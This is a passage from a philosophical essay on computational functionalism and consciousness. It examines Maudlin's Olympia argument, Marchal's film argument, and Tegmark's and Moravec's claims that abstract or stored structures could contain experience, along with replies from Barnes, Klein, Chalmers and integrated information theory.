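Philosophers discussed scattered minds before Egan wrote about them. Maudlin describes Arnold Zuboff's "The Story of a Brain" (1981), which takes a brain apart in stages. Zuboff first stretches the connections between its neurons. Signals would then arrive late, so he replaces the connections with an "impulse cartridge" for each neuron, which stimulates it exactly when its neighbours would have. Finally, he scatters the neurons across the universe, where each still fires on schedule. Zuboff uses the strangeness of this result to question whether the state of a nervous system determines what its owner experiences.

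Maudlin replies that this is no problem for computational functionalism. In the intact brain, neuron B would not have fired if neuron A had not, but once the cartridges are in place, B fires whatever A does. A program specifies what each state would lead to, so the scattered brain no longer runs the original program. The strangers' lamps don't run it either, and Chalmers's conditions on implementation exclude them on similar grounds.

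A computational functionalist can therefore reject the dust theory because nothing in the dust depends on anything else. But this kind of dependence concerns what would have happened if things had been different, and it can hold between two objects even when neither acts on the other. Maudlin used this fact to argue against computational functionalism.

### Olympia

Suppose the three-state machine with the dead button, described earlier, sits next to a working three-state machine that is switched off. The button is wired so that a press at any tick would stop the first machine and start the second in the correct state. The pair now follows the whole table, including the entries for a press, even if nobody presses the button and the second machine never moves. If somebody then cuts the wire and the button stays unpressed, the pair goes through the same motions as before but no longer follows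 the table.

Maudlin shows how to do this for any finite run of any program. He starts with Klara, a clockwork Turing machine that may have to be as large as the solar system. A Turing machine reads and changes symbols on a tape, one place at a time, and a table tells it what to do next. Klara's tape is a row of water troughs, in which a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Maudlin assumes for the sake of argument that one particular run of Klara's program produces a toothache. He then looks for the laziest machine that could carry out the same run:

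1. Move the troughs so that they lie in the order in which Klara visits them. If Klara visits a trough twice, put another trough at the later stop and join the two with a pipe, so that they always have the same water level.
2. Replace Klara with an armature, an arm that carries a hose along the row from left to right. Set up rods and barriers in advance so that the arm fills, drains or ignores each trough exactly as Klara would have done.
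3. Put a float in each trough, and latch it at the water level that the arm should find there. The latch opens when the arm arrives, so the float moves only if the level is wrong.
4. Beside each stop, place a copy of Klara in the state that the original would have reached there, with a block of wood jamming its gears. Run a chain from the block to the float.

A run with four stops might look like this:

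| Stop | Trough on Klara's tape | Water when the arm arrives | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Full | Drains it |
| 2 | 6 | Empty | Nothing |
| 3 | 5 again | Empty | Fills it |
| 4 | 9 | Full | Nothing |

The trough at stop 3 starts full, but its float is latched in the low position. Draining the trough at stop 1 also drains this one through the pipe, so the float is at the right level by the time the arm arrives. Neither the floats nor any copy of Klara moves during the run.

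Now suppose trough 9 had been empty. At stop 4 the float would have dropped and pulled the block out of the fourth copy. That copy would have taken over from there, and another chain would have stopped the arm. A fifth copy sits at the end of the row to continue the program if the arm completes its trip.

Maudlin calls the whole device Olympia, after the automaton in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*. He counts Olympia as in a given state of the program if a running copy of Klara is in that state or the arm is passing the corresponding stop. On this definition, Olympia does what the program requires for every possible tape, so it runs the program. The arm alone doesn't run the program, because it performs the same actions whatever the troughs contain. At most it computes a constant, like a machine that always prints 5.

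### The contradiction

Maudlin argues that three premises can't all be true:

1. Any machine that runs the right program on the right data has the toothache.
2. A machine that performs only a trivial computation doesn't have it.
3. Two systems with exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences during that period.

If the chains are intact, premise 1 implies that Olympia has a toothache during the run. If somebody has removed the chains, only the arm is left to do any computing, and premise 2 implies that she has no toothache. But the arm and the water do the same things in both cases, so premise 3 implies that she has a toothache in both runs or in neither.

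Maudlin calls premise 3 the supervenience thesis. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first can't differ without some difference in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two physically identical paintings, which must have the same colours in the same places. Maudlin supports his thesis with evidence from neuroscience that stimulating particular parts of the brain causes pains and visual experiences at the time, and that different kinds of mental activity go with different patterns of electrical activity.

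A computational functionalist might answer that the chains make a physical difference because they change what Olympia would have done. Maudlin replies with the example of a pinball machine. Removing pins that the ball never comes near changes how the machine would have behaved after a different launch, but the ball still follows the same path for the same reasons.

He also makes the change to Olympia as small as possible. Someone could leave all the chains in place and hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy of Klara, without touching them. If a float pulled out a wooden block, the gears would jam against the metal. With the metal in place, the copies can no longer take over, so Olympia has stopped running the program. The toothache should then disappear because of pieces of metal that nothing touches.

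In another version, the chains slowly rust until they would snap if anything pulled them. Maudlin thinks the computational theory implies that the toothache suddenly stops at that point. This slightly overstates the problem, because chains rust at different rates and a functionalist could say that the toothache fades as the chains to one copy after another become too weak to work. But the toothache would then fade because of changes in slack chains that nothing pulls, which is hardly less strange.

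Maudlin applies the same reasoning to brains. In his example, a perfect recording shows every neuron in someone's brain firing identically on two occasions, but before the second, a connection broke between neurons that were silent both times. Researchers would conclude that the person had the same experience twice, and it's hard to believe that the broken connection gives them any reason to doubt it.

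### Giving up a premise

Maudlin gives up premise 1. He concludes that running a program is never enough for experience, although it may be necessary. He still allows that a brain made of silicon, or of pipes and water tanks, might be conscious if its parts acted on one another as neurons do. His argument is therefore compatible with most of what people find attractive about substrate independence. He rejects the further step from "these parts affect each other in the same pattern" to "this system would have behaved in the same way". His conclusion does not support the dust theory, because the states in the dust neither affect nor depend on one another.

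Another option is to reject premise 3 and accept that idle dispositions matter. Campero and colleagues note that integrated information theory already does this, because it counts a system's inactive elements as well as its active ones. They also point out that an artificial neuron can carry information by not firing, just as a zero in a list of numbers does. But they think anyone who makes experience depend on unrealised possibilities must explain how it does. They report Colin Klein's argument that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have been active, not by disabling ones that would have stayed idle.

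Kanai and Ma, who list Olympia among the objections to computational functionalism, seem to need this reply too. By their standard, a system shares a brain's organisation only if it would respond to interventions on its parts as the brain would. Olympia probably fails that standard, because pushing its arm back one stop would not have the same effect as returning Klara to an earlier state. But the pieces of metal would also change how a system responds to interventions, even if nobody ever intervenes, so Kanai and Ma's theory still makes experience depend on objects that nothing touches.

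Premise 3 could also be false because experience depends on something other than present activity. It might depend on how the activity came about, or on nothing physical at all, as Bruno Marchal concludes from his film argument.

Maudlin thinks that giving up premise 2 would "tear the guts out" of the idea that minds arise from complex computation. Hardcastle (1993) comes close to giving it up in *Conscious Computations*. She compares the toothache to multiplication. Suppose a machine multiplies the water levels in pairs of tanks, and one number in every pair happens to be zero. The machine only ever drains tanks, and its parts for multiplying other numbers stay idle. She says Maudlin's reasoning would also make a computational theory of multiplication impossible, which is absurd.

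Hardcastle argues that multiplying two particular numbers depends only on current activity, while running a multiplication program also depends on what the machine would do with other numbers. Similarly, having a particular experience requires only the right activity, while being a conscious system requires the whole program. The arm alone would then have the toothache without being a conscious system. She accepts an even odder case, in which the wind blows the leaves in her backyard into a pattern that momentarily mimics her brain as she woke up that morning. She thinks the leaves would then have the same experience.

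The comparison with multiplication is not very convincing. If the idle parts are missing, we can say that the machine multiplied by zero or that it merely drained some tanks, and the choice makes no further difference. But whether something hurts doesn't seem to depend on which description we choose. Hardcastle's answer also makes the dust theory harder to resist. If a chance arrangement of leaves can have an experience, then the states of a mind don't need to come from a working system, and it becomes harder to explain why a long enough series of such arrangements would not be a stream of experience.

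### What counts as running a program?

Maudlin's argument also depends on his claim that Olympia runs the program. Barnes (1991) denies this in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, arguing that a system computes only if its input is an active cause of the computing. Water levels affect what Klara does, but during Olympia's run the arm would move in the same way without the troughs beneath it. On Barnes's account, then, Olympia doesn't run the program with or without the chains, so it has no toothache in either case and the contradiction disappears.

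This condition seems reasonable, although an input could be an active cause in a trivial way. For instance, someone could redesign Olympia so that full troughs push the arm along with a paddle and empty ones with a spring. The water would then help to cause every step without affecting what the arm does next. Barnes would have to require the input to cause the activity in the right way, by making the machine go into one state and not another. The resulting theory is close to Maudlin's suggestion that we need to consider active causes as well as programs. Barnes and Maudlin would disagree mainly about whether to call it a computational theory.

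Klein agrees with Maudlin that experience depends on activity, but he denies that computing requires all of the idle structure. On his dispositional account, whether a system is computing depends on changes in the intrinsic properties of its active material. A system can therefore run a program on some inputs even if it couldn't run it on others. A calculator with a broken 7 key still adds 2 and 3. Fixing the key would let it do more sums, but its addition of 2 and 3 was already real. By the same reasoning, attaching copies of Klara can't turn the arm's movements into a toothache.

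A calculator whose only working keys are 2, 3, + and = can still add 2 and 3 with its ordinary circuits, so breaking the other keys one by one does not reduce it to a recording. A sign that lights up with a 5 does no adding. The difference lies in how each device actually produces the 5, not in what would have happened otherwise. Klein's account rightly places the difference in the actual process, but it still has to specify exactly which changes make the calculator's process an addition.

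Klein returned to the problem in *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015). An O-machine is a Turing machine that can get certain answers from an "oracle" in a single step instead of computing them. He argues that a device that merely reproduces a fixed series of changes counts as an O-machine, even if it would have behaved like an ordinary Turing machine on other inputs. The rods and barriers that control the arm resemble an oracle, because the right actions were worked out beforehand. On this view, Olympia does compute, but with different basic operations from Klara's. A functionalist who ties the toothache to Klara's way of computing therefore doesn't have to attribute a toothache to Olympia.

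If Barnes or Klein is right, a functionalist can answer Maudlin's argument and still hold that minds are computations. But both require more than a correct sequence of states. The dust contains neither inputs that actively cause the next state nor a material whose changes carry out the steps. Functionalism defended in either way is therefore a less useful starting point for the dust theory.

### Marchal's film

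Marchal published a similar argument in French in 1988, a year before Maudlin's paper. Standish (2016), in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, explains it in English. It begins with an artificial brain, a network of simple units in a glass plate that signal to one another with light. The argument then takes the brain apart:

1. Film the plate while the network is having some experience.
2. Cut connections between the units, and project the film onto the plate so that its light triggers each unit exactly when the missing signal would have done.
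3. The units no longer affect one another, so take away the plate and leave the film running through the projector.
4. The projector's lamp has nothing left to do, so switch it off.
5. Only a moving strip of film remains. Motion is relative, so this is equivalent to a strip that stays still while an observer moves past it.

Marchal argues that if only physical activity mattered, the experience would survive every step. The film would then be conscious exactly when an observer was moving relative to it, which is absurd.

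The projector does the same thing as Zuboff's cartridges. In *Objections et raffinements*, part of his thesis, Marchal (1999) contrasts machines that are accidentally correct with those that are counterfactually correct. A plate lit by the film is accidentally correct, because its units go through the right states but would have done so even if one of them had failed.

Someone who thinks that experience depends on physical activity can object to step 3. The units no longer affect one another, but they still light up when the film shines on them, and that activity was supposed to produce the experience. Taking away the plate stops that activity. Maudlin's supervenience thesis is more careful, because it only allows removing objects that are doing nothing. But Marchal can reach a contradiction without the later steps. After step 2 the units are doing what they did before, but the network has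 stopped computing, so the film creates the same conflict as Olympia.

Standish raises a different difficulty. The film shows this particular experience only because a working network had it earlier, so the experience may belong to the original run and not to the screening. Durham's backwards run had the same problem, because the computer first had to work through the Copy's states in some other form. According to Standish, Marchal avoids the difficulty by asking which physical activity supports an experience at a given time and place. Projecting the film doesn't make the experience happen at the time of the screening.

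### From the film to physics

Maudlin and Marchal agree that the computational theory conflicts with the claim that experience depends on physical activity. Maudlin therefore gives up the theory, while Marchal keeps it and gives up the claim. Marchal introduces the theory with a story about a doctor who offers to replace a patient's dying brain with a computer that runs the same program. Anyone who would say "yes, doctor" has accepted the theory. In a mailing-list post, Marchal (2009) writes that, given this conflict, one can keep the theory only by associating consciousness with "the logical, immaterial, relation between the states".

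This alone doesn't make the physical machine superfluous. Someone could agree that experience depends on how states are related, including what each would have led to, and still require a physical system whose states are related that way. A lamp with a working reset switch would have gone off if someone had pressed the switch, but this is true only if the lamp exists. Similarly, even if Olympia's idle copies matter only because of what they would have done, they must exist for it to be true that they would have done it.

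Marchal must therefore also assume that a computation can produce experience even if nothing physical carries it out. This assumption is a version of the structure claim, and it takes him further than Maudlin. It is easy to miss because "experience depends on logical relations" can be mistaken for "experience depends only on logical relations".

A separate argument of Marchal's tries to make the hardware irrelevant in another way. It uses a program called the universal dovetailer, which runs every possible program a little at a time. It can't finish one program before starting the next, because some programs never stop. In Standish's description it begins like this:

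| Turn | Program | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 1 |
| 2 | Second | 1 |
| 3 | First | 2 |
| 4 | Second | 2 |
| 5 | Third | 1 |

If the computational theory is true and some computer runs the dovetailer for long enough, every possible experience will occur. Many of the programs will pass through your present state of mind and then continue differently. You can't tell by observation which of them you are, and Marchal argues that there is no single fact about what you will experience next. What you should expect depends on all the programs that continue your present state, not on whether the computer is electronic or a child moving pebbles.

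Marchal concludes that the laws of physics are regularities in what observers experience across all these computations, and so are not fundamental. In principle, one could derive them from the mathematics of computation, which arithmetic can express. In one respect, this is more radical than Tegmark's view that our world is one particular mathematical structure, which a physicist could hope to write down. Marchal thinks no single computation is our world, because infinitely many of them agree with everything we have experienced so far.

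The argument from the dovetailer assumes that something runs it. Standish calls a universe "robust" if it has room to run enough of the dovetailer to produce every experience a human could have. In a small universe that ends too soon for this, the hardware still matters because it determines which programs run. Marchal devised the film argument to show that physical hardware has no role even there, but the argument doesn't show this without the further premise about computations that nothing carries out. In a robust universe, the dovetailer shows only that what we observe would be the same on any hardware. It doesn't follow that we need no hardware, just as a chair still needs some material even though it needs no particular one.

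Standish thinks the conflict between the computational theory and physical activity arises only if there is a single universe. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum process happens in some branch of reality. The water levels will then differ in other branches, and Olympia's idle copies of Klara will start working there, so they are not really inert. He adds that such a multiverse is robust anyway, and that Marchal's conclusion about physics then follows by way of the dovetailer.

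His suggestion formally removes the contradiction but leaves the puzzle much as it was. It's no easier to see how a piece of metal could stop a toothache by jamming gears in another branch, with no detectable effect on this one, than how it could do so without ever touching the gears. Standish also mentions another way out, which is that a conscious program has to receive unpredictable input from its surroundings, so no computation without inputs can be conscious. He answers the apparent counterexample of dreams by pointing out that a dreaming brain still processes random noise from its own synapses. Requiring unpredictable input would exclude Maudlin's fixed run, though it's unclear why unpredictability should affect whether there is a toothache if the inputs turn out to be the same either way.

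Marchal's position also doesn't fit the apparent order of the four claims about substrates from weakest to strongest. He accepts the structure claim, that an abstract computation is enough for experience, but rejects the record claim. He writes that a description of a computation contains the right information but isn't a computation, because it lacks the logical relations between the steps. The abstract three-state machine has those relations in its table, but a sheet with ABCABC written on it and a reel of film don't.

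## Could a world that is described but never run contain experience?

Marchal holds that an abstract computation can produce experience but that a record of one can't. Tegmark also ends up with abstract structures, but he gets there by way of a record. In the part of his 2007 paper that deals with simulated universes, he begins with a computer that is running a world with people in it. He then takes away the running, most of the data and finally the computer:

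1. The time that the inhabitants experience is not the computer's time.
2. The computer could therefore store the whole four-dimensional history of their world without calculating any of it.
3. The format of the data makes no difference to the inhabitants, so someone could compress the data.
4. The compressed description would probably fit on a single memory stick.
5. It would be absurd if the existence of this stick decided whether the world is real.

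If all of this is right, the people in that world have their experiences even if nobody ever runs it or writes it down.

### The computer's time and the inhabitants' time

The claim about time is the easiest to accept. A Copy in *Permutation City* lives more slowly than a person and can't tell from the inside. Tegmark adds that general relativity usually has no natural, well-defined time for a whole universe, and that in quantum gravity, time may be only an approximate property of the parts that work as clocks. So there is usually no natural way to match a computer's steps, which happen in a single order, with moments of the whole simulated world.

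If lightning strikes two distant towns, one observer may find that the eastern strike came first and another that the western one did, and neither is mistaken. A program that simulates the storm may calculate one strike before the other, but the order of calculation isn't a fact about the storm.

None of this depends on the mathematical universe hypothesis, and a functionalist can accept all of it. But even if the order of the work can be chosen freely, all of the work still has to be done.

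Tegmark tries to eliminate the need to run a simulation by viewing our universe as a four-dimensional spacetime that "merely is". On this view, the computer only has to specify a history, and anyone who wants to watch can read out the moments one by one. The cosmologist John Barrow had suggested that if our universe is a computer program, its laws can involve only functions that a computer can approximate. Tegmark answers that this restriction applies only if the computer calculates the history step by step rather than just storing it.

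However, a four-dimensional universe contains brains, spread out in time, while a record of it contains rows of electric charges. Someone who believes in four-dimensional spacetime but rejects the MUH can say that only the brains have experiences. Tegmark can ignore the difference because he thinks the world is its structure, which the record captures completely. So storing the history is enough for experience only if the MUH is true, or if experience depends solely on the content of a series of states.

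### Compressing a history

Suppose the three-state machine starts in A and ticks once a second for a year, and nobody presses its button. A full record of its states after the start has 31,536,000 letters. We can compress it to "start in A and follow the table for 31,536,000 ticks". To find the state after 20,000,000 ticks, we divide 20,000,000 by three and get a remainder of 2, so the state is C.

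Tegmark points out that the laws of physics allow the same kind of compression. A description of the universe only needs to store its state at one time, the equations, and a routine for solving them. The universe's early state might be very simple, since cosmologists have proposed candidates that take only a short paper to define.

Such a description would cover far more than one history. In quantum mechanics, the simple starting state leads to every branch of the Level III multiverse, and singling out one branch would take extra information. Describing a whole set often takes less space than describing one of its members. For example, the phrase "all strings of a hundred binary digits" is short, but most of the individual strings have no description much shorter than a hundred digits.

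Compression makes a bigger difference than Tegmark allows. The full record of the machine's year includes a letter for the state at tick 20,000,000, but the compressed version does not. It implies that the letter is C, but someone has to divide 20,000,000 by three to find that out. A brain probably has no such shortcut, so recovering one of its later states would mean working through the earlier ones, which amounts to running the simulation.

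Someone could therefore accept that a full record contains experience but deny that a compressed one does. Different formats are interchangeable in a running computer because they all support the same changes of state, but a stored description doesn't change at all. If a compressed description is still enough for experience, then experience can depend on states that follow logically from the description, even where nothing physical corresponds to them. This view still assumes a physical record, but it is already very close to the claim that the abstract structure is enough.

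### Does the stick make a difference?

Many people will share Tegmark's sense that whether a world is real can't depend on a memory stick. But they may conclude that the world isn't real with or without the stick. Only the earlier claims about stored and compressed histories rule out that conclusion, so the final step won't persuade someone who rejects those claims.

It does raise a problem for someone who thinks that a record is enough for experience but that unwritten structures don't exist. Suppose the last copy of the stick burns on a Tuesday. The history of the people it described has its own time, and no moment in it corresponds to our Tuesday, so we can't say that their experiences stopped then. If the stick matters, there are two options, both strange. Either burning it makes no difference, so that a stick that lasted for a second was enough for whole lifetimes, or burning it cancels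 lives that people had already lived.

Tegmark also argues that the world could be real even if its existence did depend on the stick. Some of the worlds in the multiverse that the stick describes would contain an identical stick, so the multiverse would support its own existence. He thinks we needn't ask which came first, because creation makes sense only within a spacetime. But this circular dependence is equally consistent with neither the stick nor the multiverse existing, just as two people who will each go to a party only if the other goes may both go or both stay at home.

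### Moravec's telescope

Moravec defends a similar conclusion by starting from mathematics. Like Plato, he holds that mathematical objects are as real as physical ones, although we can't perceive them with our senses. Plato had only his mind to study them with, so he was limited to simple objects such as a perfect sphere, which seemed very different from a scratched marble ball. Moravec compares computer simulation to a telescope that lets us see mathematical objects as complicated as the physical world, including their scratches and inhabitants. He thinks our own world is just the abstract world that happens to contain us.

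For Moravec, a robot, a brain, a simulator or a book is only "a way of peeking" at a mind that exists independently. He uses this view to answer two objections to machine minds. Some critics say that a machine's function is an interpretation from outside, while human minds supply their own meaning. He replies that the abstract mind includes its interpretation of itself. Others worry that a robot might act like a person without feeling anything. He replies that every mechanism, including the human brain, can be interpreted as mindless or as having a mind, and we can choose whichever interpretation is useful. An engineer repairing a robot may temporarily prefer the mindless interpretation, as a brain surgeon does.

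He argues that the alternative leads to a regress. If an interpretation isn't a reality in its own right, it has meaning only within some larger world. That world is in turn an interpretation that needs a larger world, and so on without end. But the regress starts only if our world also needs an interpretation, and someone who thinks our world is concrete can deny that.

Moravec allows almost anything to count as an image of an abstract world, including dreams and random gibberish. More detailed images blur together fewer worlds. The sheet reading ABCABC shows what the three-state machine does when nobody presses the button, but not what a press would do. A press could lead from each of the three states to any of the three, so the sheet fits 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 different machines, including the one with the working button and the one with the dead button.

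This ambiguity was a problem for the claim that a record produces experience, but Moravec can reply that all 27 machines exist anyway and that the sheet describes them all imprecisely. Tegmark is stricter, since he requires a table or an algorithm to define each relation of a structure. People can imagine many things that have no mathematical definition, and he denies that such worlds exist.

The comparison with a telescope is misleading in one way. A telescope forms an image from light that a star sent out, so the image is evidence that the star existed. Nothing travels from an abstract mind to the book that describes it, and an author can describe a detective in great detail without giving us any reason to think the detective exists. Moravec could say that simulations often surprise the people who write them, just as proofs surprise mathematicians. This shows that there are facts about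 what follows from a set of rules, but not that anyone has the experiences the rules describe.

### Descriptions and the things they describe

A natural objection to the memory stick example is that a description of a process isn't the process. Chalmers's *Online Appendices for Reality+* makes a similar distinction between novels and virtual worlds. He doubts that the events of a novel usually take place in the reader's head, because readers rarely have anything like an interactive model of the novel's world. A novelist may have more of a model, and for a few novelists writing might be a full interactive simulation, in which case the events would have the limited reality of a dream.

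Unlike a novel, the text game *Colossal Cave Adventure* has a database that keeps track of virtual objects, and players interact with them. Chalmers counts this as a genuine virtual world. He finds something similar in a game of *Dungeons and Dragons*, where notebooks, props and the players' memories serve as the database. By this standard, a memory stick that nobody plugs in is more like a novel than a virtual world.

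Chalmers also imagines a machine that gives customers the experiences they want. It scans a customer's brain, runs millions of simulations of how the brain would react to different environments, and finds one in which everything goes well. It then replays that environment to the customer. The environment is a recording, but the customer's working brain has the experience, whereas on Tegmark's stick the brain is a recording too.

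Tegmark can reply by agreeing that the stick only describes people and that their experiences belong to the structure, though this weakens his argument. He distinguishes a structure from its descriptions, saying that the equations of a final theory would describe the structure and that the structure would be the world. Scientific American's *Physics Is Pointing Inexorably to Mind*, an opinion piece, misstates his view when it claims that he grants existence only to descriptions.

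But if a stored world feels real to its inhabitants only because its structure exists whether or not anyone records it, then the record doesn't give them their experiences and can't help to show that structures contain experiences. The memory stick argument therefore explains well what the MUH implies, but provides little independent support for it.

Chalmers considers a case in which a described world is supposed to have effects without existing. "Experience World" contains only conscious states. Under its only law, these states always match those that would occur in an ordinary world, which the law specifies by that world's starting conditions and laws. The inhabitants of Experience World seem to live in a world like ours, but nothing exists around them. Chalmers isn't sure that such a law is possible. He argues in the *Online Appendices for Reality+* that for the law to work, Experience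 World would need further states that reflect those of the ordinary world, so it would contain more than experiences.

This argument seems right about a world whose contents depend on a description of some other world. Tegmark's structures don't depend on another world in this way, so the argument doesn't refute him. But it does make a compressed description harder to treat as a substitute for everything that follows from it.

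### Can anything happen in an abstract world?

Abstract objects such as numbers cause nothing, so it's hard to see how an abstract person could have a toothache that makes her go to the dentist. In *Idealism, or Something Near Enough*, Schneider uses the contrast between abstract and concrete objects to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Physicalists usually think the world consists of concrete things and events in space and time. But fundamental physics describes particles in mathematical terms, and mathematical entities seem to be abstract.

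A defender of the MUH can reply that the toothache and the dentist belong to the same structure. The structure as a whole isn't anywhere, but it contains places and relations between earlier and later states. Tegmark agrees that an abstract structure has no effects on anything outside it, since no relations connect one Level IV universe to another. Our failure to notice effects from such worlds is therefore no evidence against them.

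Whether relations inside a structure can be causes remains in dispute. In 7 + 5 = 12, the result depends on the numbers added, since replacing 5 with 6 would give 13, but the 5 doesn't cause the 12. A critic can accept that an abstract machine's table is full of such dependence and still say that real causes must also make their effects happen.

Tegmark's best answer is that physics doesn't need the idea of one state producing the next. The equations for a planet's orbit relate its positions at different times, and they work as well for calculating the past as the future. They contain nothing about one position producing another. This shows that physicists can calculate without the idea of production, but production might still exist.

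### Structures that something instantiates

In *Reality+*, Chalmers keeps much of this emphasis on structure but stops short of Tegmark's conclusion. Structural realism is the view that successful theories are right about the relations in the world that their mathematics describes. *Information, computation, and reality* reports that Chalmers distinguishes two forms of this view: "it-from-structure", on which the relations are all there is, and "it-from-structure-from-it", on which something further stands in those relations, although we can know only the relations. He draws the same distinction for digital physics in his précis of the book, where bits may be fundamental or may rest on something that isn't made of bits.

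The lamp on a timer instantiates the three-state machine, whose table can be defined mathematically without any lamp. Chalmers requires physical theories to involve the same kind of causal structure that he found missing in the dust, so he rejects the idea that the world is pure mathematics.

In chapter 22 of the book, Chalmers defends ordinary knowledge by arguing that our physical theories are about structure and that a simulation of our universe would have the same structure. Our theories would therefore be true even if we lived in the simulation. But on his account of computation, the simulation has that structure only while its states affect one another in the right way, so the argument doesn't extend to a description stored on a memory stick.

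In *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, Chalmers considers people, such as brains in vats, whose surroundings differ from what they believe while their experiences stay the same. He asks whether their beliefs about hands and trees would be true. He assumes that somebody has experiences, which is what is in doubt for a world that nobody runs, so his argument does not show that a structure is enough to produce a mind.

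Hamlin (2025) gives a more recent philosophical defence of Tegmark's view in *The universal theory of structure*. Structural realists have trouble explaining how physical structures differ from mathematical ones, which Steven French has called the collapse problem. Hamlin argues that they should accept that there is no difference. He separates a weak form of the MUH, that mathematics can describe physical reality exactly and completely, from the strong form, that physical reality is a mathematical structure. He thinks the weak form leads to the strong one if structures exist whether or not anything instantiates them. He admits that the weak form is not certain, because the idealisations in physics may keep the mathematics from matching the world exactly.

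Hamlin also identifies a difficulty for the view that structures exist only in their instances. If everything is a structure and every structure needs an instance, then each instance is itself a structure that needs another instance, and so on forever. The regress stops only if some structures have no instances or if something at the bottom isn't a structure. Tegmark and Hamlin accept structures without instances. Hamlin concedes that this requires positing a very large number of abstract objects and explaining how anyone could know about them.

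People who favor a bottom layer of reality that isn't structure can't learn from physics what that layer is like, because physics describes relations. According to one tradition, we already know part of what it is like because we have experiences.

### Russell and the feel of things

Newman attacked Russell's view, quoted in *The Concept of Structure*, that from perceptions "it is only structure that we can validly infer". The astronomer Arthur Eddington made a similar point in the 1920s when he compared physics to a set of pointer readings, which leave the nature of whatever moves the pointers unknown. Russell and Eddington both contrasted this limited knowledge with our knowledge of our own experiences, which is direct. Philosophers now call the view that the hidden nature of matter either is experience or gives rise to it "Russellian monism". Its defenders include Philip Goff and Galen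 Strawson.

If they are right, a complete record of the relations in a brain would leave out what makes a toothache hurt, and so would the abstract structure, because it consists only of relations. This objection is more fundamental than the complaint about descriptions because it applies even if all mathematical structures exist.

Two examples in the *Online Appendices for Reality+* show why colour is harder for a structuralist to explain than size. In the first, everything on an imaginary planet, including the people, is twice as large as on Earth. A person there who looks at a two-metre object has the same experience as her double on Earth who looks at a one-metre object. Most people think that both see correctly, which suggests that size is a matter of relations. In the second, Chalmers considers the idea that redness is the power to cause reddish experiences in normal conditions. This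 explains an apple's redness by its relations to people, but it assumes reddish experiences without explaining them.

The problem is harder to avoid when a structure is symmetrical. Tegmark discusses a group with three elements, 0, 1 and 2. Its rules include 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 2 = 1 and 1 + 2 = 0, and all of them stay true if 1 and 2 trade places. A creature's only sensations might be two qualities related in the same symmetrical way, so that exchanging them would leave every relation unchanged. If exchanging them would change what the creature's life is like, then the structure doesn't determine its experience. Human colour vision may not be so symmetrical, but the objection requires only that such a creature be possible.

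Tegmark has to say that the exchange changes nothing. In his favour, the creature could never notice the exchange or tell anyone about it. A world with exactly the structure of ours would also contain a Russell who wrote the same books for the same structural reasons, so people's writing about felt qualities is no evidence that those qualities go beyond structure. A Russellian can answer that we know our pains by having them, not by observing what they make us write. As with the Copy that counted to ten while Durham shuffled its states, both sides predict the same reports, so we can't use them to decide who is right.

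### Cause-effect power

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, gives a more specific reason to think that a stored or abstract world contains no experience. The theory ties experience to a system's power to affect itself. *Part II* of The Shape of Experience describes the theory's basic axiom as the claim that to exist is to have cause-effect power. A cell, for example, has this power because it responds to nutrients and signals, and makes a difference by growing and dividing.

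A record fails this test. If we turn a working lamp from dim to off, it goes to dim at the next tick instead of bright. But if we change the first B in the record ABCABC to an A, the next letter is still C. The paper and ink have some physical effects on each other, but these have almost nothing to do with what the letters mean and would be about the same for a shopping list.

Integrated information theory rules out experience in much more than records. Under the theory, a computer's experience depends on how its circuits affect one another, not on how the neurons in a simulation do, so a computer that runs a perfect simulation of a brain may have little or no experience. Anyone who accepts this rejects the claim that a mind can run on any suitable hardware, and the argument for minds without hardware starts from that claim.

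The abstract structure is a less clear case. To calculate how integrated a system is, the theory's supporters start with a table that gives the probability of each next state for every state the system could be put into. They then compare the whole system with what remains when they cut it into parts. An abstract machine can have the same table as a physical one, so the calculation would give the same result for both. The theory excludes the abstract machine by adding an axiom that only things with real causal power exist. Tegmark would dispute this, because he thinks causal power is one more pattern of relations. The theory therefore gives a reason to reject the MUH only to someone who already believes that causation is more than such a pattern.

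### The passage of time

Experience seems to flow, but a mathematical structure never changes. A critic can argue that a structure might contain every event in a person's life without any of those events actually taking place.

The usual reply comes from the block-universe view, on which past, present and future events are equally real and no moment is objectively "now". Many physicists and philosophers favour this view because of relativity, in which observers can disagree about whether distant events happen at the same time. If it is correct, our own world as a whole doesn't change either, yet we have experiences, so an unchanging structure could contain them. At each moment of a life, that moment seems present to the person, who remembers earlier moments but not later ones. Tegmark uses this to explain why his frog sees time pass in a structure that never changes.

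An experience of movement could occupy a short stretch of the observer's path through spacetime, instead of being assembled from separate motionless moments. This matters because seeing a bird fly past is more than seeing it in one place and remembering it in another, so a row of such moments might not add up to an experience of change. Motion itself occupies a stretch of the block. If time is drawn running upwards, a parked car is a vertical line and a moving car is a sloping one. The line doesn't move, but its slope represents the car's speed, and that slope belongs to a stretch of the line, not to an isolated point.

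This reply works if the block-universe view is true. Some philosophers hold that only the present exists, or that the present really moves. If either view is right, no unchanging structure can be our world, and the MUH is false whatever we think about minds.

The block universe also gives less support to the claim that the memory stick contains experience than to the claim that the structure described on it does. In a block universe, successive states of a brain occur at different times, whereas the records of those states sit side by side on the stick and exist at the same time. Tegmark can reply that "a second later than" and "a millimetre to the right of" order things in the same way, and that only the order matters. This reply works only if time is nothing more than its pattern of relations. Someone who thinks that a second differs from a millimetre in some further way can accept that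 past and future are equally real and still deny that anybody on the stick is experiencing anything.

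## If every structure exists, why is our experience orderly?

Egan has his own reason for doubting the dust theory, which applies even if scattered states can make up minds. He argues that our universe "obeys far simpler and more homogeneous physical laws" than observers need. If every arrangement of the dust that contains lasting observers is real, he says, arrangements in which chaos surrounds the observers outnumber those with uniform laws by billions to one. We should therefore expect to see chaos, but we see uniform laws instead.

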